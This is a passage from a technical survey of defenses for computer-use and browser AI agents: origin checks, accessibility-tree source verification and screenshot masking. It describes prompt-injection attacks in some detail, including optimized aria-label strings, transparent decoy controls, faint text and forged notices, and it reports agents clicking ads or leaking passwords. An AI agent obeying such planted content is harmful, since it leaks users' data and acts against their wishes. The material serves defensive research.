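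| No dialog, in a page-only screenshot | A yes-or-no dialog from airline.example | Genuine, but missing from the picture | Pass its text to the model, labelled as the site's words |
| The airline's address in an address bar | Full screen | Page content | Leave full screen by command and start again |

An agent can still click on a box labeled as page content, such as a cookie notice that covers the Continue button. The label means that the box comes only from the site, which has no authority to request a system password or approve a download.

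### What vendors pass beside the screenshot

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* says the harness should return a screenshot after each batch of actions. According to *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, a reference page for the company's Java library, the returned item contains the image, some identifiers, a status and any safety checks the developer has acknowledged, but no field for the page's address. The guide also advises developers to keep a list of allowed domains and block everything else, so their harness has to read the address itself.

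An earlier version of the tool seems to have accepted the address. Microsoft's documentation for the tool on its Azure cloud, as of December 2025, describes an optional field called current_url, which the service used to check whether the current domain was relevant to the conversation and whether it was sensitive. Another check looked for adversarial content in the screenshot. If any of these checks raised an alarm, the service returned the model's next action with a pending safety check. These features probably belonged to OpenAI's preview model, which the company shut down on 23 July 2026, according to Orgo, a supplier of computers for agents.

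OpenAI's guide also lets users approve browser permission prompts in advance. The matching check matters more when an agent has that approval, because the agent won't ask anyone before it presses a fake "Allow" button.

The sample code in Google's *Computer use* sends the page's address with every screenshot except the first. The code doesn't check the address, so sending it helps only if the model detects a problem. The code also reads the address just after taking the screenshot, so if the browser moves to another page in between, the model receives a screenshot of one page with the address of another.

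Anthropic's browser tool has a structured record of tabs called browser_state. The harness lists every open tab, marks the active one, and reports any tab that an action opened. If the harness counts pop-up windows as tabs, this record can expose a fake login window just as the operating system's window list can.

The model doesn't always receive the record with the screenshot. Anthropic's service converts the record to text only when the result already contains text or reports a download, so if a harness returns only an image, the model won't see the address. The text puts each tab's title directly before its address, and a site could put another company's address in its title. Anthropic bans line breaks in titles, which should at least prevent a site from adding a false line to the list of tabs.

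Anthropic's desktop tool has no field for the page's address or a window's owner, so the model has to read the address from the screenshot.

Neither Google's sample nor Anthropic's tab record includes frame origins, the full-screen setting or open dialogs. Both companies' formats allow text beside the image, so developers can add this information. OpenAI's guide supports custom harnesses that can also add it.

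### Which origins Chrome's agent may use

A browser can also use its knowledge of origins to limit what an agent sees and touches. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described Google's design for this, called Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps a set R of origins that the agent may only read and a set W of origins where it may also click and type:

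the agent may read from origin o only if o ∈ R ∪ W  
the agent may act on origin o only if o ∈ W

If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome withholds its content from the model. Only origins in W can receive data the agent has read, so a misled agent could still leak data between the sites in a task, but not to an unrelated site.

The model that plans the task proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each is relevant. The gating function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a page can't influence it directly. When the planner requests a new origin, a variant of Google's "User Alignment Critic", a Gemini model that receives only a description of the proposed action, checks the request first. The critic also checks moves to a new origin that a page starts itself. A fixed rule restricts model-written addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could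 carry private data to an attacker's server.

For the travel agent, the airline's origin would belong in W. If a malicious advertisement in a separate frame drew the grey box, the model would never see it, because the advertiser's origin is unrelated to booking a flight. The sets would not help if the airline's own page drew the box. The gating function would also have to classify an unfamiliar payment company's frame as necessary, or the agent couldn't pay.

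Parker gives no figures for how often the gating function makes either kind of mistake. Google's first implementation was simpler than the design and tracked only W.

### Agentic browsers that mix origins

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how browsers with built-in agents handle the same-origin policy, the rule that stops a page from reading or changing documents from other origins. Browsers have had this rule since 1995, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. An agent that can read every document and type into any of them could carry information between origins on an attacker's behalf.

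The researchers tested seven products in January and February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode. They built test websites and manually checked whether each agent could read a frame from another origin, other tabs, or the text hidden behind the dots of a password field. They also checked whether each agent would type into the page on instructions from the user or from the page itself.

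Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet all read embedded frames from any origin. Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Atlas without Agent Mode read none, even those from the page's own origin. However, Edge with Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from several origins at once. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read masked passwords, and Claude for Chrome could also run scripts inside frames from other origins.

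The result for Chrome seems to conflict with Parker's account, in which the model doesn't see unrelated frames. This may be because the first version was simpler, or because the design covered only tasks where Gemini acts on pages, not requests to summarise them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also doubt the design itself, because it's unclear how Chrome judges which frames are relevant or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

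The researchers demonstrated data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the outer page used the agent to copy text from an embedded frame. In another, the frame took text from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access needed for the same attack, but their simple injected instructions didn't work on those browsers.

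The evidence for a practical attack is weaker than the evidence about access. In the basic test of whether agents obey a page, the researchers told each agent to follow the page's instructions, a command a real victim would be unlikely to give. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The study also recorded what agents did, not everything they could do, so a refusal might reflect the model's training rather than a barrier in the browser. A more skilful injection might overcome such a refusal.

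After reading a page, an agent can lose track of where its information came from. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked ChatGPT to combine information from named tabs, it sometimes attributed facts to the wrong tab. Comet answered a question by combining details from pages it had visited throughout the experiments. They describe how this could help a phishing site that impersonates a bank. The agent might recognise the site as fake during the visit, yet later give the user the site's false phone number because it didn't keep the warning with the number. A harness should therefore store the origin of each piece of text it keeps, as well as showing the current page's origin beside the screenshot.

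### What a correct address leaves open

An address identifies the site, but other people may have written some of its content. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in web page content such as comments and advertisements, and reported success rates of 80% to 100% against four web agents. A forged system notice in a product review would come from the shop's own origin and pass any address check.

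Lookalike domains raise a different problem. The browser reports them accurately, but a model may misread "vv" as "w", and careless code may search for the right name anywhere in the address. A search for "airline.example" would accept "airline.example.test", which belongs to whoever owns "example.test". The harness should extract the host name h and compare it with the expected domain d:

accept h only if h = d, or h ends with "." followed by d

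The second condition also accepts every subdomain, so it is too broad for a site that lets its users publish on subdomains. Domain names with letters from other alphabets have an encoded ASCII form, and comparing that form exposes a substituted letter. These checks only help if the expected domain, d, comes from the user, a saved login or another source that the site can't edit.

Each embedded frame also needs its own comparison. The airline's address doesn't identify who receives a card number typed into a payment frame. The surrounding page can also draw a false card field over the frame, so the frame's reported position doesn't prove that a field seen there belongs to it. On Android, accessibility data can omit frame origins. If the harness can't obtain a frame's origin, it can at least treat everything inside the frame as third-party content.

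The browser has no record of dialogs drawn by the operating system or other programs. If a grey box appears in a desktop screenshot and the browser reports no open prompt, the box isn't one of the prompts the browser reports, but it could still come from the operating system or another program rather than the page. The harness has to check the operating system's window list before it can attribute the box to the page. When a program like Xu's covers the whole screen, the browser's report may be accurate but describe a page that isn't visible.

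## Checking an element against the accessibility tree

The accessibility tree lists individual buttons, while the operating system's window list covers only whole windows. The tree can also cover every program on the screen, because screen readers have to work with all of them. A harness can look up the grey box in the tree to find which program supplied it, and often which part of that program.

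### What each platform provides

Windows calls its accessibility interface UI Automation. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a tree that starts at the desktop, with application windows below it and menus, buttons and text fields below those. Each element has a name, a control type, a value and a bounding rectangle. A program can also look up the element at a given screen coordinate.

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) lists roles, names, values, positions, states and supported actions among the information the macOS Accessibility API provides. Linux desktops use an interface called AT-SPI. On Android, each node has text, a class, a package name and a set of optional fields called extras.

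All four also offer some way to identify the program behind an element.

| Platform | What identifies the program |
|---|---|
| Windows | A process ID, which the harness can compare with the owner of the window |
| macOS | A process ID for each element |
| Linux | The process behind the program's connection to the accessibility service |
| Android | The package name of the app that supplied the node |

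A process ID is only a number, so the harness has to look up which program file the process is running. It shouldn't rely on the application name in the tree, because each program sets its own name.

### A system dialog and an imitation

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) includes part of a real accessibility tree from an Ubuntu desktop where Chrome had a forum page open. The tree had 2,730 nodes, and only 448 belonged to the page. Chrome's tabs and toolbar were in their own branch, and everything on the page was under a node with the role "document-web".

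The simplified example below uses the same layout for the travel agent. It includes three permission boxes that could look alike in a screenshot. The program gnome-shell draws the desktop's panel and some of its system dialogs.

```
desktop-frame
  application "gnome-shell"
    dialog "Permission needed"
      push-button "Allow"          <- drawn by the desktop
  application "Google Chrome"
    frame "Passenger details"
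      tool-bar
      alert "Permission needed"
        push-button "Allow"        <- drawn by the browser
      document-web "Passenger details"
        dialog "Permission needed"
          push-button "Allow"      <- drawn by the page
```

A web page can give a fake dialog box the same role, name and button as a real desktop dialog. But the browser builds the page's part of the accessibility tree, and it puts everything from the page under a document node. To check a box, the harness finds its node and follows its parents up the tree. If it reaches a browser's document node, the box is page content. Otherwise, it looks up the process at the top of the branch.

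The harness needs to check an element's parents rather than search for a familiar class name. In the tree from Seip and colleagues, Chrome's toolbar had the class "ToolbarView", but the same field also held the class names that a site's author writes in HTML. A page could therefore give one of its own elements the class "ToolbarView".

A single capture of the accessibility tree can take up to 200,000 tokens, according to Seip and colleagues, so the harness should check the element in code and send the model only the result. It should use the unfiltered tree for this check. Some harnesses shorten the tree by removing nodes without a name or text, which can drop an advertising banner that is clearly visible on the screen.

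Some harnesses use a browser automation library to read only the page's accessibility tree. That tree excludes the browser's own interface and the desktop, so every node in it is page content.

### Which fields are evidence of source

A field in the accessibility tree is evidence of where an element came from only if the suspected attacker can't write to it. An attacker who controls a website can write to some fields but not others, as follows.

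| Field | Who sets it | Evidence of source |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID or Android package | The operating system | Yes, for the program |
| Location under a document node | The browser | Yes, if the process is a known browser |
| Role, name, value and description | The program, or the site for page content | No |
| HTML id and class | The site | No |
| Screen position and size | The program, or the browser from the site's layout | No, but useful for matching a node to the screenshot |

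Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, showed how an attacker can exploit the fields that a site writes. Their agent used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and received each page as a text accessibility tree. The attacker added a string to the page's HTML that ended up in the tree. Seip and colleagues say these strings were in aria-labels, the HTML attributes that give screen readers a name for an element.

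The strings were not readable instructions. An automated search changed them piece by piece to make the model more likely to produce the attacker's chosen action. To find a string t that would work for many user requests, the search minimised:

−Σᵢ log p(y | preᵢ + t + postᵢ)

Here y is the attacker's chosen output, and preᵢ and postᵢ are the parts of the i-th prompt before and after the string. Johnson and colleagues used 25 requests for each of five real websites, then tested the resulting string on 200 requests per site. The lowest success rate was 83%, on a tour company's site where the attacker wanted the agent to click a banner ad.

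Johnson and colleagues also trained one string on copies of eight login pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent leaked the username, the password or both on six of the eleven. But strings trained on one model failed on the two other models the team tried, and the agent was more likely to resist when the user's request had only one obvious action.

A source check would not have stopped the click on the advertisement, because the advertisement was a real element of the page and the harness would have correctly labelled it as page content. Text in the tree misled the model, so a harness that uses the tree only to check sources should not show the model the elements' names and descriptions.

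### What Android's tree leaves out

The document node separates a page from the browser, but the agent may also need to distinguish between documents within the page. Ahn and Lee tested whether Android's accessibility data makes this possible. They used WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps, to open their test page with one document embedded in another. Each document contained different marker text, and a script in each confirmed that the browser had recorded two separate origins.

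They collected the accessibility nodes with an ordinary accessibility service, then again with extra code inside Android's delivery system. Both marker nodes had the package name of the app that hosted the WebView, the same class and the same types of extra field (position, hint text and the role "paragraph"). No field gave the document's origin. The only web addresses in the log came from the host app's address bar.

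The researchers found the same gap on an unmodified Google version of Android 16 with an older WebView. They recorded only the first 80 characters of each value and didn't search nested values in full, so the finding applies to the fields they inspected and doesn't prove that an accessibility service can't recover an origin.

The container around the embedded document had the role "iframe". A harness could therefore refuse to act on anything inside an embedded document, but it couldn't use these fields to tell a payment company's form from an advertisement.

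#### Blocking actions by app

Ahn and Lee built two prototypes to test what source information can do. The first, the application-source monitor, uses only package names. In its main configuration, Android logs every app whose content the agent has read in the past 60 seconds. If the agent then tries an action with side effects, such as sending a message, the monitor blocks it if the log is empty, or if the log contains an untrusted app and the user hasn't confirmed the action.

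In the tests, one app contained content designed to make the agent send a message to the attacker's target. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B selected that target in all ten trials, and Phi-3-mini did so in all nine recorded trials. The monitor blocked all of these messages, but it also blocked all 20 harmless messages in the comparison trials because the agent had read the same untrusted content first. In a separate check, it flagged a harmless task because an app from the previous task was still in the log.

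Such false rejections could be common in ordinary work, because users often refer to information without stating it. Ahn and Lee examined AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. Of 81 sensitive values (such as recipients and amounts) in the correct actions, 44 appeared in the agent's environment but not in the user's request. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the count was 25 of 57.

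Ahn and Lee also tried marking the untrusted content for the model without blocking any actions. With an obvious injection, Qwen2.5-7B never chose the attacker's target, but four rewordings of the injection succeeded in 28 of 40 trials. The monitor blocked all ten attempts using one of these rewordings, in a version where the test software supplied the list of sources. Code therefore enforces a correct source label more reliably than the model acts on one.

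In separate trials without the monitor, larger commercial models did better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the attacker's target in 0 of 59 attempts and GPT-5 in 0 of 49. Ahn and Lee caution that these results don't prove the models are robust, since a different injection might work.

#### Checking the origin of selected text

The second prototype, a source-reference gate, supplies the missing origin. A modified browser attaches the document's origin to each node, and Android stores that origin in a record with a copy of the text to be shared. The agent receives only a reference to the record. When it sends a request to share the text, the gate looks up the record and checks whether the origin is on an approved list.

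Ahn and Lee first called the gate directly, so the test didn't depend on a model making a mistake. They put identical text in an approved document and an unapproved one. The gate sent the text from the approved document and blocked the copy from the other. When they turned off the origin check, it sent both.

They then ran 24 trials in which Qwen2.5-7B chose which text to share, with four styles of injection used in the unapproved document to try to influence its choice. The agent never chose the unapproved text, so the gate had nothing to block, and the only evidence that it can block an attack comes from the direct calls. The prompt also identified the approved text, which Android's real accessibility data would not do. The prototype can't verify that an origin record came from the real browser, so a malicious app might be able to forge one.

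The gate applies Ahn and Lee's rule that an action needs both an eligible source and the user's authorisation. It checks the source against a list of approved origins, and the authorisation against a single-use grant that specifies the text, recipient and operation. In the tests, software issued these grants in place of a user.

### Missing, outdated and moved nodes

The tree often omits things that are visible on the screen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) that content a program draws itself may have no nodes. A long list may also lack nodes for items the program hasn't rendered yet. Liu and colleagues add that remote desktops, media timelines and image-only buttons can be hard to identify from the tree.

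Liu and colleagues divided a set of macOS tasks by whether the important elements had useful accessibility data. The success rates they report imply that this data was missing or unreliable in about 24% of the tasks. Giving the coding agent Codex their accessibility tools raised its success rate from 45.2% to 55.3% on the tasks with good data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the others.

Nodes can also become outdated. A program may remove a button and create another with the same name, or insert an element that changes the positions of everything after it. So a name or tree position is not enough to identify a node the harness read earlier. The system built by Wang and colleagues looks up each target again before acting, and does not proceed if the target is missing, ambiguous or different.

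A website can create some of these problems deliberately. Seip and colleagues describe two HTML attributes that change the tree without necessarily changing the screenshot. aria-hidden removes an element from the tree, and sites normally use it on decorative elements. aria-owns gives an element a different parent in the tree, so a rule that trusts one part of the page may also cover content from another part.

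Suppose the travel site draws the grey box and marks it with aria-hidden. The box appears in the screenshot but has no matching node under the page's document node. A harness would be wrong to conclude from the missing node that the box comes from the system. It should require a matching node in a system process before it accepts a dialog as genuine. The other attribute, aria-owns, is less useful for this attack because it can only refer to elements in the same document, so it can't move the box out of the page's branch.

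### Content that agents see and people don't

Agents can also respond to elements that a person looking at the screen would miss. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, modified 13 open-source Android apps to lead agents to a decoy control. They set the changes in advance, without knowing what users would ask for.

For agents that read the accessibility tree, the researchers added tiny transparent controls with persuasive descriptions. They also changed the descriptions of real controls, for example to make a working button seem locked. For agents that use screenshots, they placed a decoy under the phone's front camera, which partly hid it from the user, but it remained in the screenshot. They added misleading text in a colour only 12 levels away from the background on the 0–255 scale.

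The test covered 546 tasks, five agent systems and three models. Li and colleagues ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful only if it worked at least twice. On average, agents pressed the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of tasks. Removing the tree from the agent's input didn't prevent this, since attacks on AppAgent, which uses only screenshots, had success rates between 56.2% and 84.2%.

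Li and colleagues tested only one agent and model at different reasoning settings, and more reasoning made the problem worse. On tasks that the apps supported, the rate rose from 43.3% with minimal reasoning to 79.1% with high reasoning. They suggest that longer reasoning may give the model more chances to treat the false text as evidence.

They also showed a screenshot with the faint text to 186 people. Nobody reported the text at first, and 37.1% still couldn't see it after the researchers said where to look. Another nine people used the app on their own phones, and none noticed the text. So a developer can't assume that a user watching the agent will spot the reason for a wrong click.

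The harness can block some of these tricks by ignoring nodes that are transparent, very small or absent from the screenshot. An app can also put text beside the clock and battery icons, where people expect system messages. If the text has a node with the app's package name, the app supplied it. Faint text is harder to remove. Li and colleagues suggest blurring or shrinking screenshots, but that can also make genuine text unreadable.

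### The risk of granting access to the tree

A program usually needs special permission to read other programs' accessibility data, and the same permission often lets it click their buttons. As Ahn and Lee recount, Jang and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs could abuse accessibility interfaces on several operating systems to bypass security mechanisms. A malicious program with this access might approve a genuine prompt itself, without having to fool the agent.

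The harness creates a similar risk if a misled model can use all of the harness's accessibility functions. It is safer to have one component read the tree and another carry out a limited set of actions. The model should not be able to call the accessibility interface directly.

### When the tree and the screenshot disagree

The tree and the screenshot can each be misleading, so the harness should accept a dialog as genuine only when they agree. For a dialog that appears to come from the operating system or browser, the rule is:

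accept = visible in the screenshot ∧ matching node ∧ trusted process ∧ not under a document node

To match an element in the screenshot, a node must be in the same place and have a compatible role and text. The table shows what the harness should do in each case.

| In the screenshot | In the tree | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| A system dialog | A matching node in a trusted system process | Accepts the dialog as genuine, then checks whether the user authorised the request |
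| A system dialog | A matching node under a browser's document node | Treats it as page content |
| A system dialog | No matching node, or an outdated one | Treats the source as unknown, and enters no password and approves nothing |
| Nothing visible | A node with a name or description | Ignores the node and keeps its text from the model |
| A button marked "Continue" | A node in the same place named "Pay now" | Doesn't click until it has resolved the conflict |

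This rule rejects every genuine dialog that has no usable node, so its false rejection rate is at least the share of genuine dialogs without one. None of these studies measured that share for system dialogs. If it were about 24%, the same as the share of macOS tasks with poor accessibility data, an agent that encountered 50 genuine dialogs would wrongly reject about 12 of them. The real share may be lower, because operating systems need their own dialogs to work with screen readers.

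Applying strict rules to the whole screen can wrongly reject many more elements. Seip and colleagues' system, which hides anything it can't establish as trusted, wrongly hid 62% to 77% of trusted elements, depending on the model that wrote its rules. A developer can reduce these errors by applying the disagreement rule only where a mistake about an element's source would matter, such as for passwords, permissions and downloads. When the rule rejects a browser prompt, the harness can check the browser's own record before interrupting the user.

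Developers can estimate m for their own agent by opening each type of dialog it is likely to need and checking whether the tree contains a matching node. They should repeat the check after operating system or browser updates, which can change the tree even when the dialog looks the same.

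## Hiding untrusted regions before the model sees the screen

Once a harness has identified part of the screen as coming from an outside party, it can mask that part, covering it in the screenshot before the model sees it, instead of just warning the model about it. The model then doesn't have to recognise a fake by looking at it, which no model can do when the fake is an exact copy of a system dialog. Three research groups published systems based on masking in 2026: Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) in July, then Secure-CUA and SA-CUA in October.

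Many tasks depend on the covered content, such as replying to a message or choosing a product from its reviews. All three systems therefore use two kinds of model: a planner that chooses actions from the masked screenshot, and an isolated model that reads the covered content and answers limited questions about it. The isolated model can't click, type or use tools. An instruction planted in a review might still mislead it, but the planner would receive only the wrong answer, not the instruction.

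### Planning without seeing the screen

The SA-CUA paper, by Seip and colleagues, traces the two-model design to a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison. A later system, CaMeL, applied the design to agents that work through structured tools, where the software can record which data came from outside. A screenshot has no such record, so CaMeL-CUA, published by Foerster and colleagues in early 2026, didn't let the planner see the screen at all.

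CaMeL-CUA's planner reads the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task. As the program runs, it calls an isolated model that processes the full screenshot, for example to find a button or check whether a step has finished. The planner can't revise the program if a page isn't as expected. In tests without attacks, Choudhary and colleagues, who built Secure-CUA, found that CaMeL-CUA completed only 13.17% of web tasks.

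Choudhary and colleagues also found that an attacker can exploit the isolated model, which chooses where to click while looking at content the attacker may have written. On a copy of a discussion site, they planted a false moderator notice saying that the voting buttons had moved. The program requested the position of the upvote button on one post, but the isolated model returned the position of the downvote button on a different post. The attack worked in four of five runs without changing the program. The model that locates buttons therefore needs a masked screenshot too.

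### One step in each system

Suppose the user asks the travel agent to apply a discount code that another customer posted in a comment on the airline's page. The comment is untrusted, and so is an advertisement showing the grey box on the same page.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, which runs a script in the page to replace each untrusted element with a numbered placeholder. To get information about a hidden element, the planner sends an isolated model the placeholder's identifier, a question and the required answer type, which can be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The harness discards the isolated model's explanation and passes the answer to the planner only if it has the right type.

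A discount code fits none of those types, so the planner has to declare the task unsolvable before the harness lets it request a text answer. The user sees the question, the covered content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer.

Secure-CUA can use the code without asking the user.

1. The harness covers the comment and the advertisement. It gives the planner the masked screenshot and a list of the covered regions, with details such as the type of element and the approximate length of its text.
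2. The planner writes a short program that chooses the next action. The program specifies which region to read, what to ask and how to use the answer.
3. The harness checks the program and runs it. The isolated model sees the requested region, with unrelated parts of the page blacked out, and returns the code.
4. The program produces an action, such as typing the code into the discount field. At this point the code is a sealed reference, so the planner can't read it.
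5. Another model locates the discount field on the masked screenshot.
6. The harness checks the target, clicks the field and inserts the code.

Choudhary and colleagues express the limit on untrusted content as an equation. Let T be the trusted part of the screen and N the untrusted part. With U and H standing for the instruction and history as before, the chosen action must satisfy:

Generate(U, H, (T, N)) = act(T, read(N))

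The function "read" determines what the system may extract from the untrusted content, and "act" determines how it may use the result. The planner fixes both before anything reads the comment. A second condition requires the click to reach the same target whatever N contains. The comment can therefore supply the text for the field but can't change which field the agent uses. If an attacker has replaced the discount code, Secure-CUA will still type the replacement, because the design does not guarantee that answers are correct.

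SA-CUA also checks the value itself. The planner receives the code as a variable whose contents it can't read. Before the agent can use the variable in an action, the harness must compare it with an expectation from a trusted source. The source could be the user's request, a contact list, an approved website or information the planner had before the task began. No component that helps form the expectation may have access to the code from the comment. Here, the airline's own page of offers might confirm the code. If no trusted source confirms it, the agent leaves the field empty.

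SA-CUA also checks the user's request before the task starts. A request to "follow the instructions on screen" fails this check because it gives the harness nothing to compare the screen with. During the task, the harness blocks clicks on covered regions. It also blocks keystrokes, with a few exceptions, when the selected field is covered.

### Who supplies the labels

All three systems depend on labels that say which parts of the screen are trusted.

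| System | Source of the labels | What happens to unlabelled content | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | The site's owner | It stays visible | Web pages |
| Secure-CUA | Rules written by hand | It stays visible | Web pages |
| SA-CUA | Rules written by a model from the accessibility tree | It stays covered | Web pages and desktop programs |

In UCM's main design, site owners mark untrusted elements in their own pages, since they know which parts display other people's content. This may take little work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 selectors (patterns that pick out page elements) to label each of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They note that OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels for its Atlas browser. But an agent can't make site owners cooperate, and the researchers added the labels themselves in their GitLab test.

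The Secure-CUA researchers wrote rules for four web applications: 18 entries for the discussion site, 24 for the online shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages. Writing such rules is practical for a company whose agent uses a few known applications, but much less so for an agent that can visit any site. Someone would also have to review the rules whenever a site changes its design.

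SA-CUA has a model write the rules from a version of the accessibility tree with the text removed. Only the length of each piece of text remains, so a comment can't address the model. The process has four steps:

1. The model receives the site's host name and category, and describes where other people's content is likely to appear.
2. It receives the stripped tree and proposes rules for what to trust, such as a site's navigation bar.
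3. It sees how many elements each rule covers and revises the rules.
4. It reads the actual text in each trusted region and checks that the site's operator wrote all of it.

The last step exposes the model to text that an attacker might have written, but the model can only remove rules at this step, so fooling it into removing a good rule would cover more of the page. In the researchers' tests, this check reduced the number of untrusted items left visible from 212 to 117. Six of the original 212 contained unbounded text, which could hold an instruction, but the remaining 117 were all limited values such as dates or prices.

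The harness stores the rules and reuses them on pages with the same address pattern, such as other posts in the same forum. Rules don't transfer safely to other parts of a site. Rules from a page of the same type exposed no unbounded untrusted text, but rules from another type of page on the same site exposed 4.8% of it.

### Covering the untrusted or uncovering the trusted

UCM starts with a visible page and covers what its labels mark as untrusted, whereas SA-CUA starts with the content covered and reveals what its rules mark as trusted. A missing rule in UCM can therefore expose the planner to an attacker's text, while a missing rule in SA-CUA only hides something useful. SA-CUA also leaves anything without a matching node in the accessibility tree covered, which limits the harm from gaps in the tree.

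Seip and colleagues compared the two approaches on 160 captures from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs. They labelled 20,744 visible items by hand and counted untrusted items with limited values separately from those with unbounded values. The table gives their results for web pages.

| Model that wrote the rules | Method | Unbounded untrusted items left visible | Trusted items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
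| Qwen3.8-27B | UCM | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | UCM | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |

UCM did much better in its own test of automatic labelling, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the selectors. Nikolić and colleagues report that, of all the element groups that either the model or the researchers marked as untrusted, the model missed 0% on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Of the groups that really were untrusted, it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab.

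Several differences help explain the gap. Seip and colleagues used other models, tested more sites, counted individual items instead of groups, and defined "untrusted" more broadly, to include anything that someone other than the site's operator could cause to change. Neither test measured labels supplied by site owners, so the 44.1% is not UCM's error rate when it is used as its designers intended.

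Even a small error rate can matter, because an attacker will look for places the labels miss. Nikolić and colleagues tested one such mistake by leaving visible the GitLab issue descriptions where they had planted their attacks. Attack success rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% for an agent without a defence. A simple written warning reduced the rate from 17% to 8%, which the test was too small to distinguish from 6%. One missed label can therefore make masking only roughly as effective as a warning.

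SA-CUA's finding of no leaks in 160 captures also has limits. Even if the captures were independent, up to about 1.9% of similar captures could still leak, at 95% confidence. Many came from the same sites, so the real uncertainty is larger.

SA-CUA errs toward hiding regions, so it covers most of what the planner could safely see. Suppose a booking requires four particular controls, each with a 56.3% chance of being covered. If the errors were independent, all four would be visible only about 4% of the time (0.437⁴). Errors on a real page tend to cluster, so a task's chances may be better or worse. The planner can also send the harness a request to uncover certain standard controls, such as a message box or an upvote button.

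SA-CUA can leave limited values, such as prices, dates and ratings, visible if they match one of 24 patterns. With these exceptions on, about 60% of such untrusted items on web pages stay visible. A price is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be false.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table gives completion rates from tests without attacks. WebArena consists of copies of working websites with tasks that software can check. The "UCM sites" are ten small websites that Nikolić and colleagues built for their own tests.

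| Test | Unprotected agent | Agent with masking | CaMeL-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-CUA, 400 WebArena tasks, average of three models | 55.12% | 53.55% | 13.17% |
| SA-CUA, 36 OSWorld tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 30.6% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA, 36 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.3% | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA, 99 tasks on the UCM sites, Qwen3.8-27B | 90.9% | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA, 99 tasks on the UCM sites, GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.9% | 49.5% | 19.2% |

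Secure-CUA lowered completion by only 1.57 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, masking raised completion on the shop's administration pages by 20.4 points. Choudhary and colleagues suggest the planner may have benefited from having less to process on crowded pages. With Claude Opus 5, the largest drop on any one site was 13.4 points.

Nikolić and colleagues found that UCM completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on their ten sites, where every element had a correct label. SA-CUA completed only about half the tasks on the same sites. The models and harnesses differed, but the comparison suggests that accurate labels greatly improve task completion. Some of the tasks also require acting on information that SA-CUA can't verify, which it refuses to do.

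Seip and colleagues tried to measure the effect of these extra checks by removing them while keeping the masks. Task completion on OSWorld fell from 33.3% to 25.0%, so the checks don't seem to be the main reason for SA-CUA's losses. However, they also removed the tool that uncovers useful controls, and losing it may have cancelled out any gain from removing the checks.

The systems also differ in the money, time and tokens they use. UCM raised the median cost of a task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and type of task. Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens than an unprotected agent but took about three times as long. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens in its successful runs, or the equivalent of 4.2 times as many with the provider's discount for repeated text. Much of that was a long set of instructions for working with a masked screen.

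### Results under attack

SA-CUA had the broadest attack test, with 185 tasks on three websites, a chat program and an e-mail program. The attackers put their content in forum posts, shared files, chat messages, software issues and e-mails. In 65 of the tasks, they presented the injection as a necessary step. On these 65 tasks, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 46.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, and on 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna, which ran each task only once. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in any of the 185 tasks. None succeeded against CaMeL-CUA either, but it completed far fewer tasks.

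In another 78 tasks, the attacker replaced a value that the agent needed, such as a colleague's e-mail address. Seip and colleagues included these because a false address has the same type as a real one, so limiting the answer type doesn't help. When they removed SA-CUA's checks but kept the masks, three of these attacks succeeded, along with one of the 65 described above. Masking therefore provided most of the protection, and the checks stopped the other four attacks.

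SA-CUA flagged all the vaguest instructions as unsafe, and the researchers then helped it by automatically supplying clearer versions. The unprotected agent still ran with the vague ones. In the e-mail tasks with replaced values, SA-CUA avoided harm mostly by failing to complete the tasks. It completed only 8% with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM against 12 attack goals on GitLab, and no attack succeeded when the labels were correct. Choudhary and colleagues did not test Secure-CUA against attacks but offered a proof of its security. The proof assumes that all attacker-controlled content is labeled correctly, the harness works correctly, and the model finds the right target on the masked screenshot.

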